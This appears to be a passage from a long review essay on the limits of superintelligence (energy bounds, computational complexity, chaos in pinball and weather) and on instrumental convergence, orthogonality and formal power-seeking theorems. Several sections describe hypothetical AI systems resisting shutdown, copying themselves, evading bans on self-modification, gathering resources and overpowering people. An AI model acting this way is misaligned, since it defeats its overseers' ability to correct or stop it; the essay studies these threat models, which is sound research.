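| Operations per second | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | about 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10⁵⁰ per kilogram |
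| Energy per operation (joules) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 3 × 10⁻²¹ per erased bit |

The columns show that both the brain and the chip are very far from the limits. Even if each of the chip's operations had to erase a hundred bits, the chip would use more than two million times the minimum energy. We can't tell from the columns whether a brain or a chip thinks better, because their operations are of different kinds.

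Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer could in principle avoid erasing its intermediate results by running every step reversibly. Today's kinds of chips will probably stop improving well before they reach the limit, because their transistors and wires need far more than the minimum energy to work reliably. Forecasters who use the limit therefore need to specify the kind of machine they mean.

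Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that computation per dollar has increased by a factor of about 1.5 each year for six decades. If energy use per operation fell at the same rate, a two-million-fold gain in efficiency would take about 36 years. They also estimate that growing investment multiplies effective computation by 2.5 each year, and better algorithms by 3. Together, the three factors give about a tenfold increase each year (rounded down), or a 10¹⁰-fold increase in a decade if the trends hold. Developers could then, in principle, run more copies of each of today's AI systems than there are people.

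It is harder to say what all this computation would achieve. Genewein and colleagues point out that ability might grow in proportion to computation, or might rise by only a fixed step each time computation multiplies, in which case even the enormous increase that physics allows would yield a modest gain. They also discuss the possibility that AI speeds up its own development so much that growth becomes hyperbolic, meaning that it would reach infinity on a definite date. No physical quantity can do that, so growth would have to slow. They expect this to happen long before that date, but they don't know when. They are certain only that progress far beyond human level would not make a system omnipotent, so it might still be unable to cure ageing or rearrange matter at will.

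### Problems that no computer can solve quickly

Even a computer that ran at Lloyd's bound would have limits. In 1998 Nielsen gave the example of a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, which asks for the output of a network of simple logic gates. The circuit is given as a short description from which a program can work out how any gate is connected, but finding the output takes about as long as going through all the gates. A 300-bit description can specify a circuit with 2³⁰⁰ gates, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would need about 10³² years to go through them.

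Mathematicians have proved that no method can solve Succinct Circuit Value quickly, even if it avoids going through the gates one by one. A method counts as quick if its running time stays below some fixed power of the length of the input. The proof uses a slow program, D, that has enough time to imitate any quick program. D runs each quick program on that program's own code and returns the opposite answer, so no quick program can do D's job. Succinct Circuit Value is general enough to encode everything D computes, so a quick method for it would also do D's job, which is impossible.

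Nielsen wrote that the result also covers quantum computers, but the proof covers only ordinary computers that follow fixed rules. Most experts would be astonished if a quantum computer could solve the problem quickly, but nobody has ruled it out.

The limits on many practical problems are less certain. A university might have to fit a hundred exams into ten time slots so that no student has two at once. Anyone can check a finished timetable quickly, but finding one by trying every arrangement could mean going through 10¹⁰⁰ of them. Computer scientists call the class of problems with quick solutions P, and the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly NP. Timetabling is one of the hardest problems in NP, known as NP-complete problems, and a quick method for any of these would give a quick method for all of NP. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, which would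 mean that P does not equal NP. Raye says in *Universal Limits on Intelligence* that, if they are right, the limit applies to every possible reasoner.

Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, because a proof would have to rule out every possible method, including those no one has thought of. The imitation argument that worked for Succinct Circuit Value doesn't work here. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that any argument of that type would still hold if every computer could consult the same extra source of answers. P equals NP with some sources but not with others, so an argument of that type can't prove either.

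Conjectured limits can also be refuted or proved. The Exponential Time Hypothesis claims that the time needed to solve a standard NP-complete problem must grow exponentially in the worst case. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced "candidate refutations" of it. If one turned out to be correct, forecasters would lose a limit that many had relied on. P might still not equal NP, since the time could grow more slowly than an exponential but faster than any polynomial. They also mention a proposed AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which would restrict how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones on problems without special structure.

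Even a proved limit of this type leaves a capable system plenty of room, because it applies only to finding exact answers to every case. Universities produce exam timetables each term, partly because real cases are rarely the worst ones and partly because they can tolerate a few clashes. In 1976 Nicos Christofides published a quick method for another of the hardest problems of this kind, finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Its route is never more than 50% longer than the best one, provided that detours never shorten a journey. A forecaster therefore can't infer that a superintelligence would schedule or plan badly. The forecaster also can't assume that it couldn't break widely used codes, because many of them depend on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors, which nobody has proved.

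A large enough quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly with an algorithm that Peter Shor devised in 1994. In a July 1998 mailing-list message, Nielsen used this algorithm to show what people can know about a process they can't follow. Experts believe that no ordinary computer or human brain could efficiently trace its steps in detail, yet a person invented it and proved that it works. Nielsen hoped people could find general principles about superintelligence in the same way, and compared them to thermodynamics, which describes the behaviour of a gas without tracking its molecules.

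### Facts that thinking alone cannot supply

A mind may also lack information that no calculation could give it. Nielsen (2023) imagines having a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power. Medicine would still be surprisingly difficult, because the theory allows many kinds of living thing. We would need observation to learn that human bodies use DNA and ribosomes, because that depends on how life on Earth happened to evolve. The same applies to the climate, psychology and any other subject shaped by history. Some experiments also need expensive equipment. The physicists who found the Higgs boson were very clever, but they still had to build an enormous particle accelerator.

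How much a mind has to observe is less clear. Nielsen suggested on Twitter that a superintelligence in 1800 could not have worked out nuclear weapons by thought alone. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the sun was reason enough to take the possibility of very large explosions seriously, since nobody then could explain what powered it. Nielsen conceded that clever minds can sometimes draw surprising conclusions from very little evidence.

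Where people already have an accurate theory, Nielsen expects superintelligence to do particularly well by thinking alone. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, was a new phenomenon that people found within existing ideas about computing. Physicists believe that quantum mechanics determines how water behaves, but as far as Nielsen knew in 2023, they still could not derive the standard equations of fluid flow from it. Present theories may likewise permit far more phenomena than people have worked out. Nielsen called the gap between humanity and omniscience vast, which leaves room for a system far more capable than people but still far short of omniscience.

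### Twelve bounces in a game of pinball

A mind with the right theory and good observations of the world can still fail to predict it. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, point out that a superintelligence might have little advantage over people both at tasks as easy as tic-tac-toe and at tasks too hard for any mind to do well. The main source of such difficulty they discuss is chaos, in which small errors grow exponentially with time.

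In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) gives the example of a ball bouncing between round discs on a pinball table. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five, because a ball that lands slightly to one side meets the disc's curved surface at a slightly different angle. Suppose the ball strikes a disc nearly head-on and the next disc is one disc-diameter away. An error *e* in where it lands changes the angle of the surface it meets by *e* divided by the disc's radius, and the direction of its rebound by twice that. Over the two radii to the next disc, this adds 4*e* to the original error, for a total of 5*e*.

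After *n* bounces the error has grown by a factor of 5ⁿ. Eleven bounces multiply it by about 49 million and twelve by about 244 million, so an initial error of a hundred-millionth of the disc's width grows as large as the disc during the twelfth bounce. From then on, the forecaster doesn't know whether the ball will hit the disc. For a disc 2.5 centimetres wide, the results are as follows.

| Error in the starting position | Bounces until the error is as wide as the disc |
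|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 1 thousandth of a millimetre | about 6 |
| The width of an atom | about 12 |
| 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ metres, far smaller than a proton | about 24 |

Predicting each extra bounce requires five times the precision. Measuring to the width of an atom instead of a millimetre is ten million times more precise, but it adds only ten bounces.

AI Impacts summarises the result by saying that predicting more than 12 bounces of a pinball is impossible in principle, because nobody can measure the ball's position more finely than an atom. That limit is too low, since gravitational-wave detectors register mirror movements far smaller than an atom. For an 80-gram pinball, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle alone would limit precision to about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which would allow a little over twenty bounces. Vibrations in the table and the air would probably make the forecast fail sooner.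 Even with perfect instruments, a superintelligence could not predict thirty bounces, so the argument still holds.

Weather is a less clear-cut example. Heninger and Johnson report that after about ten days, simulations of the atmosphere do worse than guessing from the local historical climate. Short-range forecasts have improved steadily, but they suspect that this took exponentially more computing power because the problem gets exponentially harder. Averages can remain predictable after the details no longer are, and a superintelligence might predict them better than people do. But predicting averages can also fail when the averages themselves shift chaotically, or when a system can settle into several different patterns depending on how it starts.

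### Steering instead of predicting

Heninger concludes from the pinball example that a player who can't predict the ball can't plan a consistently successful strategy, which limits anyone's skill. In the discussion under *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, a reader replied that controlling something usually means staying out of situations that demand genius. Good pinball players do this by catching the ball on the flippers and shooting it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, so that it spends little time among the discs. Heninger describes this strategy too, but he and his critics disagree about how much the chaotic part of the table matters when a player can avoid it.

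An agent can sometimes also steer a ball that is already among the discs. Suppose a player can measure the ball's position to a thousandth of a disc's width and nudge it after every bounce. The error grows to five thousandths before each nudge brings it back to one thousandth. The player can continue for a thousand bounces with the same instruments, while predicting all thousand in advance would require a precision of one part in 5¹⁰⁰⁰. The nudges can be tiny because the table magnifies them just as it magnifies errors.

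Steering only works while the player stays in contact with the ball and corrects errors faster than they grow. If the player stops, the ball becomes unpredictable again within a few bounces. An opponent can also make steering harder by basing decisions on random numbers the player can't foresee.

Some readers objected more broadly that the argument from chaos proves too much. If plans generally fail because chaos is common and nobody can predict chaotic systems for long, then human plans should generally fail too. Yet people have reached the Moon and survived winters in Antarctica. The argument can limit a superintelligence without ruling out these achievements only if people have already found nearly all the regularities worth exploiting. Nobody has shown this, and it would imply that human progress is nearly over as well. Kaj Sotala, then at the Foundational Research Institute, reached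 a similar view from research on human expertise. He found real limits to prediction but thought that AI could still improve substantially on people through better simulation and pattern recognition.

The objection defeats the idea that chaos would keep a superintelligence close to the human level overall, but it doesn't refute Heninger and Johnson's own claim. They accept that many tasks have ample room above human ability and argue only that some have a low limit on performance. That limit matters when an agent can't reach its goal another way. A farmer who can't know next month's weather can build a greenhouse, but a system asked on which day next summer a storm will hit a particular town can't avoid the forecasting problem unless it can control the storm.

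Heninger and Johnson think this limit on prediction may protect people from manipulation. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, and Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, though they say nobody yet knows how chaotic the whole brain is. This would frustrate a plan that depended on one message making a particular person do a particular thing a year later. It would protect people much less in a conversation, where a persuader can watch each reaction and adjust, as human swindlers do. And someone who sent a message to a million people would only need to know roughly how many would respond.

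A system that wants to cure diseases and one that wants to defraud pensioners face the same limits, so a forecaster can't use the limits alone to predict how their behaviour will differ. The limits become useful for predicting behaviour when the forecaster also assumes something about a system's goals. For example, Landauer's principle implies that any machine that keeps erasing its memory needs a continuing supply of energy. Whether the machine would try to get more energy depends on whether more computation would help it achieve a goal.

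## Goals that agents with very different aims would share

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes three ways to predict how a superintelligence would behave, one of which should work even if we know almost nothing about its ultimate goals.

### Design, inheritance and shared reasons

The simplest way to predict such a system's behaviour is to ask what its designers wanted. If they succeed in giving it a goal and the goal stays the same, the system will pursue it, and a more intelligent system will pursue it more resourcefully. Prediction might also be possible if someone built a digital mind by copying a human brain in fine detail. The copy might keep the person's motives, perhaps even after engineers had made it far more intelligent. Bostrom advised caution here, because errors in the copying or later alterations could corrupt those motives.

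In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that language models trained on human writing absorb human values along with human knowledge, because most authors write what their readers will find acceptable. If he is right, studying people could help forecasters learn something about a superintelligence descended from today's models. That inference would weaken with each round of further training that rewarded something other than resembling human writing.

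Bostrom forecast in 1998 that the world would settle into whatever state best served the values of influential people. This forecast also relies on design. He called it the track hypothesis because once events are on the track towards one of these states, they continue until they reach it. If those people cared only about pleasure, for example, matter would end up arranged to produce as much of it as possible. But the hypothesis assumes that one set of values wins outright and that its holders want as much as possible of something. Rivals with different values might instead divide the world or keep fighting over it.

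Bostrom's remaining way to predict an agent's behaviour is to look at its situation, which can give it reasons to act that hold whatever its final goals are. The agent delivering medicine, for example, had a reason to call ahead whatever it was carrying. A more intelligent agent is more likely to notice such reasons, so Bostrom thought this method would become more useful as intelligence rose.

### The goals on the list

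Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, made an early and influential case for such goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) he called them drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In a 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so it will try to prevent that. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and to take resources. It has a reason to study and improve itself, since a better algorithm would help in every later game. Omohundro thought attempts to forbid self-improvement would fail. If programmers gave the robot a revulsion against rewriting its own code, it might build a second machine to do the rewriting.

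Bostrom settled on five shared goals. Each has a general reason behind it, and each has exceptions.

| Goal | Why it usually helps | A case where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its final goal | A copy or a successor would do the work just as well |
| Keeping its final goals | A future self with the same goals will work for them | Others will only make a deal with an agent that changes its goals |
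| Intelligence and knowledge | Better decisions make success more likely | The agent can get reliable advice more cheaply |
| Better technology | The agent gets more of what it wants from the same inputs | Rebels or rivals could turn the technology against it |
| Resources | Matter, energy and time serve almost any project | Collecting them costs more than they bring |

The sea squirt is a natural example of an exception to the shared goal of gaining intelligence. Bostrom notes that its larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

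Of these shared aims, keeping the same final goals has the most exceptions. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, with the idea that an agent might add a desire for revenge to its goals, even revenge that would badly harm the agent itself, and show this to its rivals so that they leave it alone. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest that AIs in a highly competitive environment might all rewrite their goals to become better at bargaining, promising and threatening, until they had nearly the same goals. An agent might also save memory by deleting a part of a complicated goal that it never expected to use.

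Even an agent that wants very little may have reason to acquire resources. Bostrom gives the example of an expected-utility maximiser that wants to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be quite certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification, so it uses more resources to check, and then to check again. Each check helps less than the one before, but the agent never stops if checking has no downside and it has nothing better to do. An agent that put even a small negative value on using resources would stop after a few checks, and LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an agent whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

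Impatience would not necessarily stop an agent from accumulating resources either. Suppose an agent cares half as much about anything that happens a century from now. Judged from today, a space probe launched then will bring half the benefit, but the resources it uses will also matter half as much. A probe worth launching now is therefore still worth launching in a century.

The word "drive" can mislead because it suggests an urge. Bostrom points out that people file tax returns without a drive to do so. *Instrumental convergence*, a LessWrong page, describes someone who sees that all airline passengers have tickets and infers that they enjoy buying them. Passengers buy tickets because they want to get somewhere, and would accept a free seat. In the same way, an agent pursues a shared goal only as long as it has a reason to, so a forecaster who treats the goal as an instinct will keep predicting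 it after the reason has gone.

### Whether any goal can go with any level of intelligence

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If instead every sufficiently intelligent mind came to care about human welfare, its instrumental goals would be much less worrying. Bostrom imagines a machine that cares only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. The machine could still be extremely intelligent, because he defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which can serve any end. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system couldn't hold a complicated goal in its memory, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

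Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He begins with AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and can have essentially any goal. Because no real computer could run AIXI, he also argues that physically possible superintelligent agents could have arbitrary goals. In an earlier version of the argument, also called *General purpose intelligence*, he says that anyone who denies the thesis must claim that no efficient program could pursue some particular goal. They must also claim that even a designer with that goal and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to write such a program. It is hard to think of a goal like this, apart from self-defeating ones such as the wish to be stupid.

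Philosophers who believe in objective moral facts can object that some goals are mistaken, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind would notice. Some also hold that anyone who fully understands that an act is wrong has a motive not to do it. Bostrom replies that the thesis could survive even if this were true, because an agent could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty people need to grasp moral facts fully. He compares such an agent to a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This character may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning.

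Nobody has shown that moral facts would motivate every possible mind. Even if they would, a forecaster would need to know those facts to predict anything from them. People disagree about how much animal suffering matters, for example, and a machine that knew the right answer might act in ways most people wouldn't expect or welcome.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raised a different objection in 2021, that the standard argument for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. They argued that a machine able to overpower humanity would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to think about which goals are worth having, whereas the orthogonality thesis concerns only skill at finding means. Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that the standard argument survives. There is good reason to agree, because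 a machine that reflects on its goals has to judge them by some standard. If all it cares about is counting sand, it will notice that caring about anything else would lead it to count less sand.

Heylighen thinks that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they learn facts and values from the same texts and use both to choose each word. He is confident that a model asked to design an efficient paperclip factory would never propose human flesh as a raw material. He could be right about language models even if the thesis is true, since it concerns which minds are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build. Forecasters care more about the likely ones. But researchers can only test Heylighen's claim on existing models, so we don't know whether it would hold for far more capable systems.

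### Whether capable agents must maximise expected utility

Omohundro thought that almost every sufficiently powerful AI would come to behave as an expected-utility maximiser. He gave the example of an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, using up time and energy without becoming better off by its own standards. If it will also pay a dollar for each move, someone can take three dollars from it on every lap. He said that, by a theorem of economics, any agent that doesn't act as if it were maximising expected utility can be exploited. Competition and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that others are already exploiting, but a machine that could inspect and rewrite itself would look for all its weaknesses in advance.

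Yudkowsky defends a similar view in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, where he asks why an AI should care that expected utility is popular with academics. He answers that an agent whose choices fit no consistent set of utilities will sometimes give up things it wants and get nothing in return.

The philosopher Adam Bales disputes this argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023). According to a summary by Harris, Bales rejects all three claims needed to predict AI behaviour from expected utility: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that people can predict the behaviour of expected-utility maximisers.

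There are simple reasons to doubt each one. Removing every inconsistency takes effort, and Bostrom points out that an agent loses little by leaving some in place if it never expects to meet a clever bookmaker or refuses all bets.

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged the link between avoiding exploitation and maximising expected utility. Suppose an agent can't rank a year in Paris against a year in Tokyo, even if the Paris trip comes with an extra $100. It might swap Paris with $100 for Tokyo, then swap Tokyo for Paris without the money, and so lose $100. An expected-utility maximiser avoids this because it gives every option a score, so any two options are either ranked or exactly equal. Thornley pointed out that an agent can also avoid it by never choosing anything it considers worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up Paris with $100, the agent would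 refuse Paris without the money, and it could do this without ranking Paris against Tokyo.

Knowing that an agent maximises expected utility doesn't help us predict its behaviour if we know nothing about the kinds of things it values. Even a traveller who goes round in circles maximises expected utility if they value a life spent going round in circles above any other.

Instrumental convergence does not depend on the theorem, however. Arbital gives a weaker condition, which is that the agent chooses actions because it predicts they will lead to some result. Thornley's traveller meets this condition, and it needs money and a working passport to reach either city. An agent can have gaps and inconsistencies in its preferences and still need energy or time for most of what it wants.

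### Agents with many goals

A further objection concerns agents that have many goals instead of one. Heylighen argues that evolution gave animals many separate reactions that stand in for survival and reproduction, rather than a single quantity to maximise. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry before finding out whether it is poisonous. These reactions often conflict, which stops any one of them from going to extremes.

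Heylighen thinks an intelligent machine would need a similar mixture of values. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which gives 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences. The real world allows far more, so no agent could score every course of action against a single goal. An agent needs many learned values to direct its attention to what is relevant. A machine that tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to plan for termites, rust, sunspots and nesting birds, and would never finish.

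His argument rules out a perfect maximiser but not a very good one. Deep Blue couldn't examine every sequence of moves either. It judged positions with many rules of thumb, all aimed at winning, and beat Kasparov. A paperclip maximiser could likewise deal with the most serious obstacles and ignore the nesting birds.

How far an agent would go to gain power depends on how many goals it has. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that "power would help many agents" does not imply "many agents will pursue power", let alone that they will pursue it until humanity has permanently lost control. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Not every flaw in a machine's goals would lead to catastrophe, either. A system that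 cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have the wrong goals but do little harm.

The bank example works because Thorstad's other goals include concern for people. A machine with a hundred goals, none of which concerned people, would not have this reason to hold back. Thorstad thinks that advanced systems are likely to understand human morality. He asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research if its sole aim were to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model could recognise what people would find wrong, but much weaker evidence of what a far more capable system would do when it could gain by ignoring moral objections.

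Bostrom's argument depends on what it means to "promote" a goal. Sharadin (2024) argues that neither of the two main philosophical accounts of promotion supports the argument's alarming conclusions.

### How the premises fare as intelligence rises

The prediction that a superintelligence would gather resources at people's expense depends on four premises, and greater intelligence doesn't make all of them more likely. The premises are that the superintelligence has stable goals, that it is good at finding ways to achieve them, that general resources stay useful to it, and that people are either in its way or useful to it.

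**Stable goals.** Intelligence alone doesn't give a system goals, but developers have commercial reasons to supply them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) notes that developers can already turn a language model into an agent by having it plan and carry out a user's task, and that such agents can replace human labour. As a system with goals becomes more intelligent, it gets better at protecting them from tampering, but it also gets more opportunities to change them, for example when it bargains with other agents or when its concepts change.

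Peter de Blanc, whom Bostrom cites, used the term "ontological crisis" for a change in an agent's understanding of the world that leaves its original goal unclear. Suppose engineers in 1850 had built a machine to make as many clocks as possible, all over the world, strike at exactly the same moment. On learning about relativity, the machine would discover that whether two distant clocks strike together depends on how the observer is moving. It could go by an observer on the ground or by one travelling with the Sun, but its original goal would not determine which. A much more intelligent machine would probably revise its concepts more often and more deeply than people have.

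A crisis of this kind seriously weakens prediction from design, because even a perfectly specified goal could turn into something the designers never considered. It weakens the claim about shared goals less, since the machine needs clocks and energy under either interpretation of its goal. That claim fails only if the new concepts leave the agent with nothing to pursue, like an explorer who wanted only to reach the edge of the Earth and then learned that it is round.

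Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. This may be right about what counts as irrational, but it doesn't settle what the agent will do. An agent deciding whether to drop a goal still has that goal, and if it chooses actions by their effect on the goal, it will usually keep it. The argument matters more for agents whose goals can drift without any decision. The premise that agents will keep their goals becomes more doubtful as intelligence rises, because the ability to keep a goal and the occasions for changing it both increase.

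The premise that an agent reasons from means to ends grows stronger with intelligence almost by definition, since a system that reasoned badly about means would not outperform people in nearly every field. But a better reasoner would also find more exceptions. A very intelligent agent would know when a copy could replace it or when a resource wasn't worth collecting, and might find ways to reach its goal without pursuing one of the usual instrumental goals.

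The philosopher Joseph Corabi suggested in 2017 that sceptical doubt might leave a superintelligence unable to act on any goal. Nobody can prove that the external world exists, or that the future will resemble the past. People act anyway, perhaps because of psychological quirks that a machine might lack. A more intelligent mind would also think of more reasons for doubt.

But doubt needn't change a decision if it applies equally to every option. Suppose the medicine agent gives a 90% probability to the whole world being an illusion, in which it scores 0 whichever road it takes. The expected utility of the mountain road falls from 8 to 0.8 and that of the valley road from 7 to 0.7, so the agent still takes the mountain road. Doubts that favour one option over another can change the decision. Bostrom mentions that a superintelligence might suspect it lives in a computer simulation run by another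 superintelligence. If it thought the other superintelligence was watching and would reward restraint, it might leave alone resources it would otherwise take. Such doubts are more likely to change what the agent does than to stop it acting, and a forecaster has no good way of knowing what the change would be.

Bostrom expects matter and energy to become more useful as technology advances, because a more advanced agent can turn them into more of what it wants and collect them more easily. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use material from elsewhere to defend it. This reasoning is strongest for a singleton, a world order with one top decision-maker and no effective rival. If rivals of similar power have already claimed everything within reach, a newcomer may have nothing left to collect.

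Undiscovered physics makes it harder to predict which resources a superintelligence would want, and how much of them. A forecaster in 1800 could have said correctly that future powers would want fuel, but would have thought of coal and timber rather than uranium, which had little use at the time. A superintelligence might similarly want something we regard as worthless and have no use for our oil fields or computers. It could also need less than we expect, since a computer that avoided erasing information would escape Landauer's lower limit on energy use. But the premise that it would want resources would fail altogether only if the new physics freed it from needing any scarce input. The general claim therefore holds up well as intelligence rises, though any specific list of resources becomes less reliable.

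Different kinds of power are also hard to compare. Tarsney shows that one can't always rank options such as control of a mine and control of a laboratory without knowing the agent's goals. He reports that Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, accepts some shared instrumental goals but doesn't count power among them. Tarsney finds the claim about power most useful for predicting agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, most obviously a superintelligence without rivals, since an agent that can bring about almost any outcome has little reason to prefer a narrower choice.

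**People as obstacles or as useful.** Greater intelligence weakens parts of this premise. A system slightly more capable than people would need them to run power stations and make chips, and would have to guard against being switched off. A vastly more capable one could build machines to do the work and might have little to fear from people. Bostrom notes that people are also made of matter that an agent could use, but there isn't much of it. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a system that could collect the rest would lose almost no energy by leaving Earth alone.

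A superintelligence might also be able to take the Earth using almost none of its resources. Whether it left people alone would then depend on whether its final goals gave them any weight, and the argument from shared goals can't be used to settle that because it assumes nothing about final goals. There would still be a reason for conflict, since people who had built one superintelligence could build another with different goals. An agent that wanted no rivals would have to prevent this, but it might do so without killing anyone, by controlling the supply of advanced chips.

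## What the power-seeking theorems prove

Omohundro and Bostrom supported their lists of shared goals with examples, which critics can answer with counterexamples. Since 2015 several researchers have tried to prove such claims as theorems. They represent a forecaster's ignorance of an agent's final goals by treating the goals as drawn at random, and then ask which options most of the possible agents would choose.

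Suppose an agent has to go through one of two doors. Behind the left door it can only make diamonds. Behind the right door it can make paperclips, plant trees or write poems. If the agent's preferences are set by giving each of the four outcomes an independent random score from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite. Someone who knows nothing else about its preferences can therefore predict with 75% confidence that it will choose the right door. If the right door led to 99 outcomes instead of three, the confidence would rise to 99%.

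The random scores represent what the forecaster doesn't know about the agent's goals, not how the researchers expect engineers to choose them. The conclusions such a theorem supports depend on how well random scores represent that ignorance and on its other assumptions about the agent and its surroundings.

### Regions, mazes and trained agents

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents an early model of this kind. As Tarsney describes it, the model divides the world into regions, and at each step the agent allocates its resources among them. Fixed rules determine how each region changes and how many new resources it yields. An agent that cares only about one region will still cut down a forest in another if spending two units of resources there brings in five, because the extra three help it in the region it cares about. It would leave the forest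 alone only if cutting it down used more resources than it yielded. The model formalizes Omohundro's claim about resources, but the result depends on the rules. Tarsney objects that a theorem with such detailed assumptions gives only limited support to a claim about a wide range of goals and situations.

The best-known theorems come from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent lives in a Markov decision process, a kind of maze with a finite number of states, and collects a reward in each state it visits. A policy is a rule for choosing moves, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

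POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(*s*) − R(*s*)].

V(*s*) is the total reward the agent can collect from state *s* by acting optimally. R(*s*) is the reward for already being in *s*, which the formula subtracts because the agent can't change it. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E averages over the possible reward functions. The fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale as the rewards.

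In one example maze, the agent can shut itself down permanently or enter a room with two places where it can stay. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state in the room has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

The theorems don't require evenly spread rewards. They apply to any set of rewards, considered across every way of shuffling them among the states. Suppose a patient agent can end up in four places, one of which is shutdown, and the rewards are 10, 2, 1 and 0. Only six of the 24 ways to assign them put the 10 on shutdown, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other 18. Turner and colleagues proved that, under their conditions, at least as many shuffles favour the larger set of places as favour the smaller one, whatever the rewards. In their example of the video game Pac-Man, with the usual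 scoring removed, most reward functions make it best for a patient player to go right when a ghost is to the left, because a dead player can reach only the "game over" state.

More power in this sense doesn't always make an option the better choice. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, describes a maze in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The move towards less power is optimal with probability 2/3, because for most reward functions going to the more powerful state first is a detour.

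Turner and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their results cover optimal policies in finite worlds, and learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated worlds. Their agent always sees the full state of its world, but in most real tasks some of it is hidden. They conjecture, but don't prove, that agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points to two extensions. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the requirement of optimality. They assumed only a decision procedure that someone can redirect towards different outcomes by changing its settings, and showed that most settings lead it towards the larger set of options. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar considered agents that learn a goal in training. They assumed that the goal fits the rewards the agent received there but is otherwise unknown.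 They proved that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can either accept or avoid it. The forecaster is then ignorant only about situations that the training left out, which is a more realistic assumption than complete ignorance.

### Power as a larger set of lotteries

Tarsney drops most of the assumptions about the agent's world. His agent moves through a decision tree, in which some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, until it reaches one of a finite number of final outcomes. A lottery is a list of probabilities for the outcomes, such as 80% diamonds and 20% trees. At each position in the tree, the agent can choose from a certain set of lotteries, and it has more power when that set is larger.

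A random agent, in Tarsney's sense, is an expected-utility maximiser whose scores for outcomes come from a probability distribution that meets three conditions. Shuffling the scores among the outcomes leaves their probability unchanged, so no outcome is more likely than another to get a high score. Every range of scores has some chance of coming up. The chance that the agent is indifferent between all the outcomes is zero. Tarsney doesn't assume that the scores are independent or evenly spread.

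He then distinguishes three strengths of convergence. A goal is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the option that serves the goal as to choose the alternative. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose that option, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every distribution that meets the conditions.

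Four propositions state how a random agent chooses between a position R and a position S, depending on how their sets of lotteries compare.

| | How R gives more power than S | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 1 | R offers every lottery that S offers, and at least one more | More likely to choose R |
| Proposition 2 | R offers every lottery that S offers, with room to adjust each of them in any direction | Chooses R with probability 1 |
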